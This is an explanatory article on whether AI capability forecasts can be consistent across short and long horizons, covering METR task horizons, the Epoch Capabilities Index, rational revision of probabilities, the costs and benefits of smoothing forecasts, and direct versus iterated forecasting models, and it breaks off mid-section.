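# Can one AI progress forecast be accurate both next year and years ahead?

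## What does it mean for an AI forecast to be consistent across horizons?

An AI forecast is an estimate of what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Research groups, company heads, academics and users of prediction sites such as Metaculus all publish them. A company choosing safeguards for its next model needs a forecast for the coming months. Someone deciding whether to start a PhD or found a research field cares about events that may be ten or twenty years away, such as the full automation of AI research. One forecast often has to serve both readers, and it isn't obvious that it can. A method that tracks the next few months closely may produce very unstable estimates for the next decade. Distant dates that never change aren't necessarily more reliable, since the forecaster may just be ignoring the news. Testing whether a forecast is consistent across horizons requires choosing among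 at least four meanings of "consistent".

### Levels, dates and the scales behind them

Some forecasts estimate what level AI will reach by a fixed date, such as how long a task the best AI system will manage at the end of 2027. Others estimate when AI will reach a fixed level, such as the Automated Coder (AC) milestone. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses AC to mean the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coders. A forecast's *target* is the date, quantity or event it is about.

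Forecasting a level requires a scale. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, proposed one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025): the *task horizon*, which METR itself calls the "time horizon". METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and, for most of them, takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs an AI agent on each task several times and fits a curve for the chance of success against task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as

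log( p(t) / (1 − p(t)) ) = α − β log₂ t

where p(t) is the chance that the AI solves a task that takes a person time t, α reflects the AI's ability, and β sets how fast success falls off with each doubling of length. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the 50% task horizon is t = 2^(α/β). With t in minutes, α = 6 and β = 1, that comes to 64 minutes. The 80% task horizon of the same system is only about 24 minutes, because the left side is then log 4, or 1.39.

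The number measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI spends on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its measurements, says agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark right or wrong. Work inside companies is messier. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks about nine minutes long at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Estimates that extend METR's scale are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of that gap arises because METR's testers lack the background that a company's own staff have. Naam cites an estimate that this alone could make up to a tenfold difference.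 The scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The other common scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a typical benchmark saturates within one to three years, meaning that the best models score near the top and the test no longer distinguishes between them. No single benchmark can therefore support a long forecast. The ECI combines 41 benchmarks by jointly estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. A model rates as more capable if it scores well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark rates as harder if capable models do poorly on it. The resulting score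 has no natural unit, so Epoch provides a curve for each benchmark that shows the expected result for a model with a given ECI. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* cautions that the spacing of the points depends on modelling assumptions, much as with IQ. A gain of ten points at the bottom of the scale need not be the same amount of progress as a gain of ten at the top.

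The scales used for forecasting also change. METR corrected an error in its calculations in March 2026 and later warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable on the task set then in use. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to a second-hand account in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecast of "the task horizon at the end of 2027" should name the task set it means, so that readers can tell a bad forecast from a change in how the horizon is measured.

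### The grid

The date on which someone makes a forecast is its *forecast origin*, and the time from the origin to the target date is its *forecast horizon*. The literature also uses "horizon" for METR's measure of task length, so a forecast with a forecast horizon of one year can be about a task horizon of 100 hours.

A hypothetical index of AI capability stands at 100 at the end of 2026, after gaining 10 points that year. A forecaster uses a crude rule that starts from the latest score and assumes every coming year will bring the same gain as the last one. This grid shows the forecasts published over three years, with the year each was made (its origin) down the side and the year it predicts (its target) across the top.

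| Forecast origin | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
| End of 2027 | *result: 112* | 124 | 136 | 148 |
| End of 2028 | | *result: 123* | 134 | 145 |

Each row shows the forecasts made on one day, from near targets to distant ones. Each column shows successive forecasts of one target as its date approaches. The diagonal (110, 124, 134) shows the forecasts made exactly one year ahead, and the first two can already be compared with the actual results, 112 and 123.

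A *revision* is the change between two successive forecasts of the same target. In the last column, the revisions are +8 and then −3. The index beat the first forecast by only two points, but the forecast for 2030 rose by eight, because the forecaster added two points for the higher start and six for three years of growth at a pace two points a year faster. The first revision can also be expressed as a date. The forecaster at first expects the index to reach 140 at the end of 2030, and a year later expects it to do so in the spring of 2030, about eight months sooner.

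The difference between two forecasts can be a revision only if both have the same target, and this is easy to get wrong with milestones. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the forecasts of November 2026, remarks that people who discuss AI timelines are often talking about different things. For example, Forethought's *Broad Timelines* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, once gave 2027 as his median year for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and more recently gave 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Those two dates don't show a three-year change of mind, because the milestone changed as well.

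### A date is a distribution

Each cell of the grid holds one number, but no forecaster is certain of that number. A date forecast is a probability distribution that spreads probability across years, perhaps with some left for "never". Most of these distributions for AI milestones have a long right tail, because an event that hasn't happened yet can't arrive before today but can arrive decades later than expected.

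Suppose a forecaster puts 30% on 2028, 25% on 2030, 20% on 2033, 15% on 2040 and 10% on 2080. The *mode*, the single most likely year, is 2028. The *median*, the first year by which the chance reaches one half, is 2030. The *mean*, the average of the years weighted by their probabilities, falls in the middle of 2036. If the last 10% moves from 2080 to 2180, the mode and median don't change, but the mean rises by ten years. If it moves to "never", there is no mean, which is a good reason to distrust average arrival dates.

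Kokotajlo's distribution for the top-expert milestone has this shape. Its mode is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that the milestone will have arrived by then. The median is 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Someone could accurately report that he expects the milestone in 2028 or in 2030, but either year alone would leave out most of what he believes. Forethought notes that readers tend to treat any named year as a deadline after which they can call the forecaster wrong, and it recommends reporting the spread. For Kokotajlo, that means a 28% chance during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later.

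### Four meanings of "consistent"

The plainest meaning is that the forecast is accurate at every horizon, from one year to four. An accurate forecast need not be smooth. Suppose a forecaster knows that a huge computing site will open early in 2029, and so predicts 110, 112, 135 and 137 for the four years in the grid. If the results match, the forecast was accurate at every horizon, despite the jump from 112 to 135.

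*Vertical stability* means that forecasts made at different origins for the same target, which share a column of the grid, stay close together. The term comes from *On Forecast Stability* (Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2023), which studies forecasts that businesses update regularly. Other writers call vertical stability "congruence" and measure it as the variance of the forecasts for the same target, which is about 10.9 for the 2030 column (140, 148, 145). Businesses care because they act on early forecasts. A firm that has ordered stock for the next six weeks pays to change the order when next week's forecast differs. But a forecaster can easily achieve vertical stability without being accurate. If he publishes 140 for the end of 2030 every year, the variance is zero, yet every forecast is off by 30 points if the index ends up at 170.

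*Horizontal stability* means that forecasts from one origin change smoothly from each target to the next. Godahewa and colleagues motivate it with supply chains, where each firm adds a safety margin to the orders it receives, so small fluctuations in predicted sales become large ones at the factory. They accept that a forecast should jump when a shop plans a promotion, and that where a series has a trend, the forecast should be smooth around that trend. Every row in the grid above is a straight line, so the forecasts have perfect horizontal stability. They have little vertical stability, because the 2030 column moves by eight points and then back by three.

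Two categories in the same taxonomy matter less here. One is agreement between forecasts made from the same origin for the same target, which Godahewa and colleagues call replicability. Such forecasts can differ when, for instance, a method with a random element is run twice. The other is stability between forecasts that differ in both origin and target.

*Coherence* means obeying the rules of probability. Suppose a forecaster gives AC a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 35% chance by 2035, and repeats both figures every year. The forecast is stable in both directions, since neither figure changes from year to year and the two are close together. But it is incoherent, because the chance by 2035 includes the chance by 2030 and so can't be lower. A coherent forecast can still be inaccurate. Chances of 1% by 2030 and 2% by 2035 break no rule of probability, but they would be a terrible forecast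 if AC arrived in 2028.

Incoherence is harder to spot when it lies between the two forms of forecast. Take the best score that any AI has reached so far, which can rise but never fall. It stands at 140 or more at the end of 2030 exactly when some AI first reached 140 on or before that day. The two statements describe one event, so they must have one probability:

P(best score at the end of 2030 ≥ 140) = P(first reaches 140 by the end of 2030)

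A forecaster whose median score for the end of 2030 is 140 gives at least an even chance of reaching 140 by then. If the same forecaster's median date for reaching 140 is 2034, the two answers contradict each other and one must change. Neither looks odd alone, so a forecaster who answers the two questions months apart, or builds a separate model for each, may never notice the contradiction.

### Keeping score

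For a forecast of a level, the simplest score is the distance between forecast and result. A probability needs a different score, because a 70% chance is neither right nor wrong when the event happens. Probabilities are usually scored with the *Brier score*, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to one event, which happens, and 20% and 90% to two others, which don't. The scores are (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, and their average is 0.31. Answering 50% to all three would have scored better, at 0.25, because the error on the 90% forecast outweighed the gains on the other two.

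Squaring the error encourages forecasters to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but announces p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest, and therefore best, when p = q. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Nguyen and Fithian use several, including the Brier score, to compare rival curves for METR's data. They can do this quickly because they hold back part of a dataset whose outcomes are already known.

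If a forecaster predicts at the end of 2026 what the index will be at the end of 2031, nobody can score the forecast until then. Comparing it with later forecasts of the same target shows how stable the forecasts are, but not how accurate. A date forecast such as "AC by the end of 2031" can come true early, but it can't turn out false before the deadline. If someone collects a hundred such forecasts and after two years scores only the settled ones, every scored forecast will have come out "yes", and the forecasters who expected fast progress will look better than they deserve.

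A forecast's date distribution can be tested sooner by splitting it into yearly questions and scoring each one when it resolves, but the first few scores reveal little about the accuracy of the later forecasts. For example, one forecaster might have a median of 2030 for AC and give it a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, while another has a median of 2045 and gives it a 1% chance. If AC does not arrive by then, their Brier scores for that question are 0.01 and 0.0001. Both scores are excellent, and they differ by only about 0.01 even though the medians are fifteen years apart.

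Evidence about the accuracy of long forecasts also accumulates slowly. A forecaster who publishes a five-year forecast every year will have six results after ten years, but consecutive forecasts share four of their five years, so one surprising year can make several of them wrong. Ten years can fit only two five-year forecasts that don't overlap, compared with ten one-year forecasts.

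## Should a forecast stay steady or move with the evidence?

Nobody can score a ten-year forecast until the ten years are up, but anyone can watch how the forecaster revises it in the meantime. If a forecaster's AI dates keep moving, it is hard to tell from outside whether the forecaster is careless or responding sensibly to news. Probability theory helps a little, because it limits how a rational forecaster's estimates can change even before the outcome is known.

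### Revisions average out to zero

Take a fixed event, such as the arrival of AC by the end of 2030. Let pₜ be the probability that a forecaster gives it at time t, using everything she knows by then. A year later she knows more and publishes pₜ₊₁. If she handles probabilities correctly, then

E[ pₜ₊₁ | what she knows at t ] = pₜ

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*: the average of its possible next values, weighted by their chances, equals its present value.

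Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 40% chance today. She thinks there is a 25% chance that next year's AI systems will be impressive, in which case she will say 70%, and a 75% chance that they will disappoint, in which case she will say 30%. The chance of an event is the weighted average of its chances in each possible case, which here is 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%, the same as her forecast today. If the average were 45%, she would already have reason to say 45%.

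So she is certain to revise her forecast, and she knows that a fall is three times as likely as a rise. But she should expect no change on average, because the rise would be three times as large as the fall. The claim that nobody can predict the direction of a rational forecaster's revisions is true only of this average. A forecast that never moves would be rational only if no relevant news arrived, which seems unlikely for AI.

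The same property holds for forecasts of a level, as long as the forecaster publishes her mean. It also holds for the mean arrival date, if that mean exists. It need not hold for the median date, and AI forecasters usually publish medians.

### Waiting moves the median

Suppose a forecaster thinks at the end of 2026 that AC has the same chance of arriving in each year until it arrives, and her median is ten years away. If h is the yearly chance, then (1 − h)¹⁰ = ½, so h is about 6.7%. That leaves a 93.3% chance that AC doesn't arrive in 2027. If it doesn't, the yearly chance is the same as before, so her median is still ten years away and moves from 2036 to 2037.

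| Forecast origin (AC has not arrived) | Median date | Chance of AC by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 2036 | 50% |
| End of 2027 | 2037 | 46.4% |
| End of 2031 | 2041 | 29.3% |
| End of 2035 | 2045 | 6.7% |

She made no mistake in any row. Her model of the world was right from the start and she never changed it, but her critics can truthfully complain that AC is "always ten years away".

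The right-hand column satisfies the martingale rule. After the first year, the chance is 46.4% if AC hasn't arrived and 100% if it has, so the expected chance is 0.933 × 46.4% + 0.067 × 100% = 50%. The median date doesn't satisfy the rule. It moves one year later with probability 93.3% and nine years earlier, to 2027, with probability 6.7%, so on average it moves about four months later. The mean date, initially 14.9 years away, also moves one year later if AC hasn't arrived, but an arrival in 2027 would move it 13.9 years earlier, so its average change is zero.

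Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, describe a similar case in politics. A candidate wins if he gets through the campaign without a gaffe. With three weeks left and an even chance of a gaffe each week, he has a 12.5% chance of winning. Each week without a gaffe doubles his chance, to 25%, then 50%, then 100%. Someone who saw only the winning campaign would think the forecasters had been too slow to raise his odds.

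The waiting example assumes that the forecaster knows the yearly chance of AC. If she is unsure of it, a year without AC should also make her favour slower models. Suppose she gives equal weight to the model above and one whose median is 40 years away, so that her combined median is about 19 years away. Ten years without AC are 1.7 times as likely under the slow model as under the fast one, so after ten such years her weight on the slow model rises to 63% and her median is about 23 years away. Her median date has slipped by 14 years in ten. Ordinary learning can therefore make a forecast slip by more than a year per year. If she instead thinks the yearly chance is rising as research advances, her median date should slip by less than a year with each year of waiting.

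A median date that moves later is therefore weak evidence against a forecaster. It is better to track the probability that an event happens by a fixed date, which also allows sharper tests.

### How much movement is too much?

Augenblick and Rabin's test compares how far a forecaster's probabilities move with how much uncertainty she loses along the way. They measure movement by adding up the squares of the revisions, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster the two quantities match on average:

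expected sum of squared revisions = expected fall in p(1 − p)

The proof takes one line of algebra. If p is today's probability and p′ is the next one, then

(p′ − p)² − [ p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′) ] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

The forecaster already knows 2p − 1 today, and p − p′ averages zero because her probabilities form a martingale. So the right-hand side averages zero at every step, and therefore over any number of steps.

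A forecast that starts at 30% has an uncertainty of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Once the question resolves, no uncertainty is left, so the squared revisions should add up to 0.21 on average. If all the news comes at once, the forecast either jumps to 100% with probability 0.3, for a squared revision of 0.49, or falls to 0% with probability 0.7, for a squared revision of 0.09, which averages to 0.21. The expected total is the same if the news arrives gradually. For example, the squared revisions along the path 30, 50, 40, 60, 40, 20, 0 add up to exactly 0.21. A forecaster who goes from 30% to 60% and back twice has accumulated 0.36 and is as uncertain as when she began.

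That contrast is suspicious but weak evidence, because the equality holds on average and individual paths vary a great deal. Under one of Augenblick and Rabin's bounds, a rational forecaster who starts at 30% has at most a 5% chance of accumulating more than 2.48 of movement before the question resolves. Reaching that total would take about 28 moves between 30% and 60%. They recommend pooling questions until the total movement is at least 3, which means about fifteen resolved questions that started at 30%.

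We can learn even less from a single question about a forecaster who seems too steady. In the waiting example, if AC hasn't arrived by the end of 2036, the squared revisions for that deadline add up to only 0.026, about a tenth of the expected 0.25. The expected value is higher because it also averages in the histories where AC arrived and the forecast jumped to 100%. The same problem affects any milestone that hasn't been reached yet, because all our records of it come from a history without that jump.

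Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than their loss of uncertainty justified, and people whose forecasts moved a lot on one event tended to do the same on others. Random reporting errors are an implausible explanation for the 20%, because they would have to scatter reports of a 50% belief over a range of nearly 50 percentage points. On the betting exchange Betfair, price movement nearly matched the loss of uncertainty once the researchers removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise, so frequent updating doesn't have to produce excess movement.

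Good calibration doesn't guarantee sensible revisions either. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a forecaster who forgets everything except the latest piece of evidence. Events she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, at every forecast horizon, yet her probabilities keep bouncing around and never settle. The test detects this problem, but it doesn't detect when a forecaster never sees some of the evidence, because her probabilities are still rational given what she knows.

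For forecasts of a level, the test requires the forecaster's stated uncertainty, because the expected sum of squared revisions to a mean equals the expected fall in its variance. The forecasts of the hypothetical AI index for the end of 2030 went from 140 to 148 to 145, so the squared revisions total 64 + 9 = 73. If those forecasts were means and the forecaster began with a standard deviation of 15 points, she expected a total of 225 by the end of 2030, and 73 after two years is unremarkable. If she began with a standard deviation of 5, she expected a total of only 25, and her revisions were much larger than her stated uncertainty implied.

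### Smoothing leaves a trace

Forecasters have reasons to dislike big revisions, which can make the previous forecast look foolish. One way to avoid them is to make several smaller revisions instead. Suppose a forecaster last published a 30% chance of an event and now believes the chance is 50%. Each time she publishes, she adds 0.6 times her last published figure to 0.4 times her current belief. Even if no further news arrives, she will publish 38%, then 42.8%, then 45.7%, with each revision 0.6 times the one before.

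The pattern holds when news keeps arriving. If dₜ is the published revision, rₜ is the change in the forecaster's actual belief and w is the weight she puts on her old figure, then dₜ = w dₜ₋₁ + (1 − w) rₜ. Nobody can predict rₜ from the past, but dₜ₋₁ is already published, so the best guess for the next revision is w times the last one. An outsider can therefore beat the forecaster by adding the revisions she is still expected to make to her latest published figure.

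In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) tested whether forecasts use all the information in earlier forecasts. If they do, their revisions are uncorrelated with past revisions. Nordhaus examined macroeconomic, energy-consumption and oil-price forecasts and found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) studied about 1,200 forecast adjustments between 1978 and 1982. They found substantial signs of rationality, but also that forecasters absorbed shocks slowly, which fits a dislike of large, rapid changes. Slow revision can also be deliberate. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that Federal Reserve forecasters may knowingly give up some accuracy at the shortest horizon to keep their forecasts consistent.

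Nordhaus's test would wrongly detect smoothing in median AI dates. In the waiting example, one year's slip is nearly always followed by another, even though the forecaster isn't smoothing. Forecasting the probability that a milestone arrives by a fixed date solves only part of the problem, because that probability tends to fall each year the milestone doesn't arrive, which also looks like smoothing. A fair test needs a pool of questions that includes events that happened.

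### What steadiness costs

Whether smoothing helps or hurts accuracy depends on how good the new forecast is. Let the old forecast of some quantity be F₀ and the new one F₁, so that the revision is r = F₁ − F₀. The forecaster publishes

S = w F₀ + (1 − w) F₁ = F₁ − w r

with w between 0 and 1. Let e be the new forecast's error, the outcome minus F₁. The published forecast then has the error e + w r. If errors and revisions average zero, squaring and averaging gives

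mean squared error = Var(e) + 2w Cov(e, r) + w² Var(r)

The first term is the error she would have had without smoothing. The last is the error added by sticking to the old forecast. The middle term can be positive or negative, and it determines whether smoothing helps.

If the new forecast is *efficient*, meaning that it makes the best use of the available information, its error e (the outcome minus the forecast) is uncorrelated with the revision r that produced it, and any smoothing reduces accuracy. If the forecaster overreacts, the outcome tends to fall short of the new forecast after an upward revision, so the covariance is negative. The best weight on the old forecast is then −Cov(e, r) / Var(r), and any positive weight less than twice that improves accuracy. A forecaster who underreacts has a positive covariance and should revise by more than she was inclined to.

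Here are some illustrative numbers, with Var(e) = 9 and Var(r) = 4. The overreacting forecaster has a covariance of −1.

| Weight on old forecast | Variance of published revision | Mean squared error, efficient | Mean squared error, overreacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 9.25 | 8.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 13 | 11 |

Even the efficient forecaster can make her forecasts steadier with little loss of accuracy if the weight is small. A weight of 0.25 cuts the variance of her revisions by 44% and raises her squared error by less than 3%. The added error grows with the square of w, however, and refusing to revise at all raises her squared error by 44%. For the overreacting forecaster, a weight of 0.5 halves the size of her revisions with no loss of accuracy.

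A forecaster's revisions give early evidence about the covariance, which matters for long AI forecasts because their outcomes take years to arrive. They do so because an error is the sum of all later revisions, counting the last step to the outcome itself as a revision. If her upward revisions tend to be followed by downward ones, that suggests she overreacts. If they tend to be followed by more upward ones, as in Nordhaus's data, she should move faster, and more smoothing would make her forecasts worse.

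The best weight on last year's forecast can depend on the forecast horizon. For example, the crude rule for the hypothetical AI index assumes that every coming year will repeat last year's gain. Suppose the yearly gains vary independently around a fixed average, with variance σ². For a target h years after the new origin, the revision has variance 2(h + 1)²σ², and its covariance with the new forecast's error is −h(h + 1)σ². The best weight on last year's forecast is therefore h / (2(h + 1)). This is 0.25 for a target one year away and 0.375 for a target three years away, and using it reduces the squared error by 25% and 37.5% respectively. The rule overreacts more at longer horizons because it multiplies one unusual year's gain by the number of years remaining.

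If instead every change in the yearly gain is permanent, the same rule becomes efficient, the covariance is zero, and the best weight is zero at every horizon. So to decide how steady to be, a forecaster needs a view on whether a fast year for AI is temporary or the start of a lasting faster pace.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Shrinking every update by the same fixed weight would therefore help a forecaster who moves her 2035 probability after every minor model release, but it would hurt her when something important happens.

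### Experiments on real series

Godahewa and colleagues tested the formula on four public datasets. Two contain monthly series from forecasting competitions, 48,000 from M4 and 1,428 from M3. The other two contain daily retail sales, with 1,000 series from the grocery chain Favorita and 3,049 from Walmart that were used in the M5 competition. They used five base models, ranging from standard statistical methods to a neural network, which they ran only on M3 and M4. They updated the forecasts from 11 or 13 successive starting points and tried weights on the old forecast from 0.2 to 1. The version that gave the most stable forecasts averages each new forecast with the last smoothed one, because users have already seen that one.

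The table shows two of their results. "Instability" is the typical change between successive forecasts of the same target. Both measures are scaled by how much each series usually varies, and lower is better. Errors are comparable only within a dataset.

| Data and base model | Weight on old forecast | Error | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 monthly, exponential smoothing | 0 | 0.656 | 0.263 |
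| | 0.4 | 0.663 | 0.190 |
| | 1 | 0.790 | 0 |
| M5 retail, pooled regression | 0 | 1.009 | 0.251 |
| | 0.8 | 0.996 | 0.062 |
| | 1 | 1.027 | 0 |

On the M4 data, a weight of 0.4 made the forecasts 28% steadier and about 1% less accurate. On the M5 data, a weight of 0.8 removed three quarters of the instability and made the forecasts slightly more accurate. When Godahewa and colleagues used an automatic rule to set the compromise between accuracy and stability for each model and dataset, accuracy usually fell by less than 2% and never by as much as 5%, while stability typically improved by 20% to 50%. The formula predicts this pattern for forecasts that are close to efficient or overreact a little.

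They suggest that smoothing suits the retail data because daily sales of single products are mostly zeros and small numbers. Such series vary little, and smoothing makes the forecasts vary less too. The monthly series have stronger trends and seasonal patterns, which smoothing across origins can flatten. Measures of AI capability also have strong trends, so they probably resemble the monthly series more than the retail series. In that case, some smoothing would do little harm to accuracy but wouldn't improve it. Even this inference is weak, because the experiments forecast at most six months ahead for the monthly data and 16 days ahead for the retail data.

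The researchers also tested horizontal stability by separating out the trend and seasonal pattern, then smoothing the remainder across neighbouring targets. On the M4 data, LightGBM, a machine-learning method based on decision trees, was most accurate when the remainder was completely flat, which reduced its error from 0.790 to 0.778. The researchers suspect that the remainder contains very little useful information in such cases. The neural network and the exponential-smoothing model were most accurate when the remainder was not smoothed.

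Godahewa and colleagues also describe work by Pritularga and Kourentzes, who argue that congruence (their word for vertical stability) and accuracy depend on the same raw errors. Suppose the hypothetical index reaches 150 in 2030. The forecasts of 140, 148 and 145 were then too low by 10, 2 and 5, which gives a mean squared error of 43. That is the sum of the forecasts' variance, 10.9, and the square of their average error, 32.1. Reducing the scatter around the same average would improve both accuracy and stability. Sticking to 140 would also remove the variance, but it would raise the squared average error to 100, making the forecasts less accurate overall. Pritularga and Kourentzes conclude that both qualities can improve up to a point, after which one may improve at the expense of the other. In their supply-chain experiments, acceptable accuracy with good congruence was often more closely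 related to good decisions than the best possible accuracy was.

The stability-aware score that Ma and colleagues published in January 2026 builds the compromise into the training of a forecasting model instead of adding it afterwards. Roughly, the score is

forecast error + λ × (change between successive forecasts)

where λ sets how much stability counts. Both parts compare whole probability distributions, so a forecast that keeps the same mean but alternates between narrow and wide ranges counts as unstable. (Their name for it is the "accuracy and coherence" score, but "coherence" there means vertical stability, not obedience to the rules of probability.)

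They fitted a seasonal statistical model to 414 hourly series from M4 in two ways. The standard method chose the settings that best predicted the next hour. The alternative minimised the new score over the next 24 hours, with λ = 0.5. On data held back from training, the alternative reduced the variance of successive forecasts of the same hour to 84.2% of the standard model's for the median series. Its squared error was 3.9% higher one hour ahead, but it was more accurate from three hours ahead onwards. The largest improvement was about 6%, between nine and twelve hours ahead.

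This is direct evidence that making a forecast more accurate at longer distances can make it less accurate at shorter ones, at least for a simple model. It is weaker evidence that stability helps, because the new training method, unlike the standard one, both penalised revisions and counted errors many hours ahead. The gains at nine to twelve hours may come entirely from counting those later errors. When Ma and colleagues weighted all 24 hours equally instead of favouring the early ones, accuracy at the longer distances improved even more, which supports this explanation.

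Their score also penalises every change equally, whether or not it improves the forecast. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that later versions distinguish "justified" revisions from "gratuitous" ones. A clothing company that raises its forecast for winter coats when the temperature drops is using new information and shouldn't be penalised. They also cite earlier work in weather forecasting that found only a weak correlation between how much successive forecasts jump and how wrong they are, so stability is a poor basis for choosing which forecaster to believe.

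### When changing plans is costly

Apart from accuracy, stability is valuable to anyone who can't easily reverse decisions based on an early forecast, such as a firm ordering stock. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the forecast of June demand is 10,000 units in January, 14,000 in February and 9,500 in March. A planner who follows each update pays for extra stock in February and can't return it in March. A slightly less accurate forecast that stayed near 10,000 would have saved her money.

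Costs of this kind justify giving up some accuracy for stability. Caljon, Vercauteren and colleagues (2025) note in *Using Dynamic Loss Weighting to Boost Improvements in Forecast Stability* that the best balance could be calculated if the benefits of accuracy and the costs of revision were fully known, but that these are hard to measure in practice. They add that users who see a forecast jump around may stop trusting it and replace it with their own judgement, which can be worse.

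Changing course is also hard for people who plan around AI. A student can't switch between a four-year PhD and a job in industry every time the median forecast changes, and a research funder can't rebuild its programme every quarter. But this difficulty isn't a reason for AI forecasters to smooth their forecasts, because planners can account for it in their own plans.

Suppose a funder prefers a short-term programme if AC is more likely than not by 2030, and otherwise a long-term one. If p is the probability of AC by 2030, the short-term programme is worth 10 × (2p − 1) units a year more than the long-term one, and switching costs 3 units. At p = 55%, switching to the short-term programme gains one unit a year and takes three years to pay for itself. At 65%, it gains three units a year and pays for itself in one. A funder who wants the cost back within a year should therefore ignore movements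 between 50% and 65%, which filters out most of the noise without changing the forecast. Someone who can switch for free can act on the same forecast at 51%.

If the forecaster smooths her forecast before publishing it, she has to choose one weight for all of these readers, and it will be wrong for most of them. Stating the weight helps. A reader who sees the published figure go from 30% to 38%, and knows that the old figure has a weight of 0.6, can work out that the forecaster now believes (38 − 0.6 × 30) / 0.4 = 50%. A reader who doesn't know the weight can't tell whether she now believes 38% or 50%.

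## Why can one model do well at six months and badly at four years?

When Ma and colleagues retrained their model, it lost some accuracy one hour ahead and gained some at longer distances. A forecaster who knew exactly how her series behaves would never face that trade-off. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes given what she knows, and the true model gives that average at any distance. Her errors would still be larger at four years than at six months, because more can happen in that time, but nobody with the same information could expect to beat her at either. So if a rival can beat a model at four years but not at six months, either the model has the wrong form (statisticians call it *misspecified*) or its estimated numbers are inaccurate.

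### One coefficient, two distances

The simplest example is a first-order autoregression, which predicts the next value of a series from the present one. It suits a *stationary series*, whose mean, variance and dependence on its own past do not change with the date. An AI example might be how far each quarter's growth lies above or below normal. If yₜ is that deviation, the model is

yₜ₊₁ = c yₜ + random shock

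The best c for predicting one period ahead is the correlation between neighbouring values, called the lag-1 correlation. To predict further ahead, the forecaster applies the rule repeatedly, so the coefficient for h periods is c^h. If c is 0.5, the coefficient for four periods is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06.

That is correct only if the true correlation between values four periods apart is also 0.06, but it could be 0.2. It would be 0.2 if, for example, a third of the variance were measurement noise and the rest came from a process whose shocks keep 74% of their size each period. The noise would lower the correlation between consecutive values from 0.74 to about 0.5, so shocks would appear to fade much faster than they do.

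If the series has variance 1 and its true correlation at distance h is ρ, a forecast that multiplies today's value by k has an expected squared error of

1 − ρ² + (k − ρ)²

The last term is the penalty for using the wrong coefficient. A forecaster who cares about accuracy four periods ahead could choose c = 0.669, because 0.669⁴ = 0.2, but the penalty then applies to her one-period forecast.

| Coefficient c | Squared error, one period ahead | Squared error, four periods ahead |
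|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.979 |
| 0.669 | 0.778 | 0.960 |

No single c gives both 0.750 and 0.960. The penalties are small here, at 4% and 2%, because today's value is little help in predicting a value four periods away. They become much larger when the series has a trend.

### Direct and iterated forecasts

A forecaster can avoid this trade-off by using a separate model for each distance, which is called a *direct* forecast. An *iterated* forecast instead applies a one-period model repeatedly, treating each prediction as data for the next. To make a direct forecast of unemployment six months ahead, for example, the forecaster looks at how past unemployment related to unemployment six months later. In the example above, she would use a coefficient of 0.5 for one period ahead and 0.2 for four, without losing accuracy at either distance.

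In practice, a forecaster has to estimate a model's coefficients. The iterated method, which applies a one-period model repeatedly, generally estimates them more precisely, but any flaw in that model carries over into the long forecasts. The direct method, which fits a separate model for each forecast length, avoids that bias but has noisier coefficients, partly because a record contains few long periods that don't overlap.

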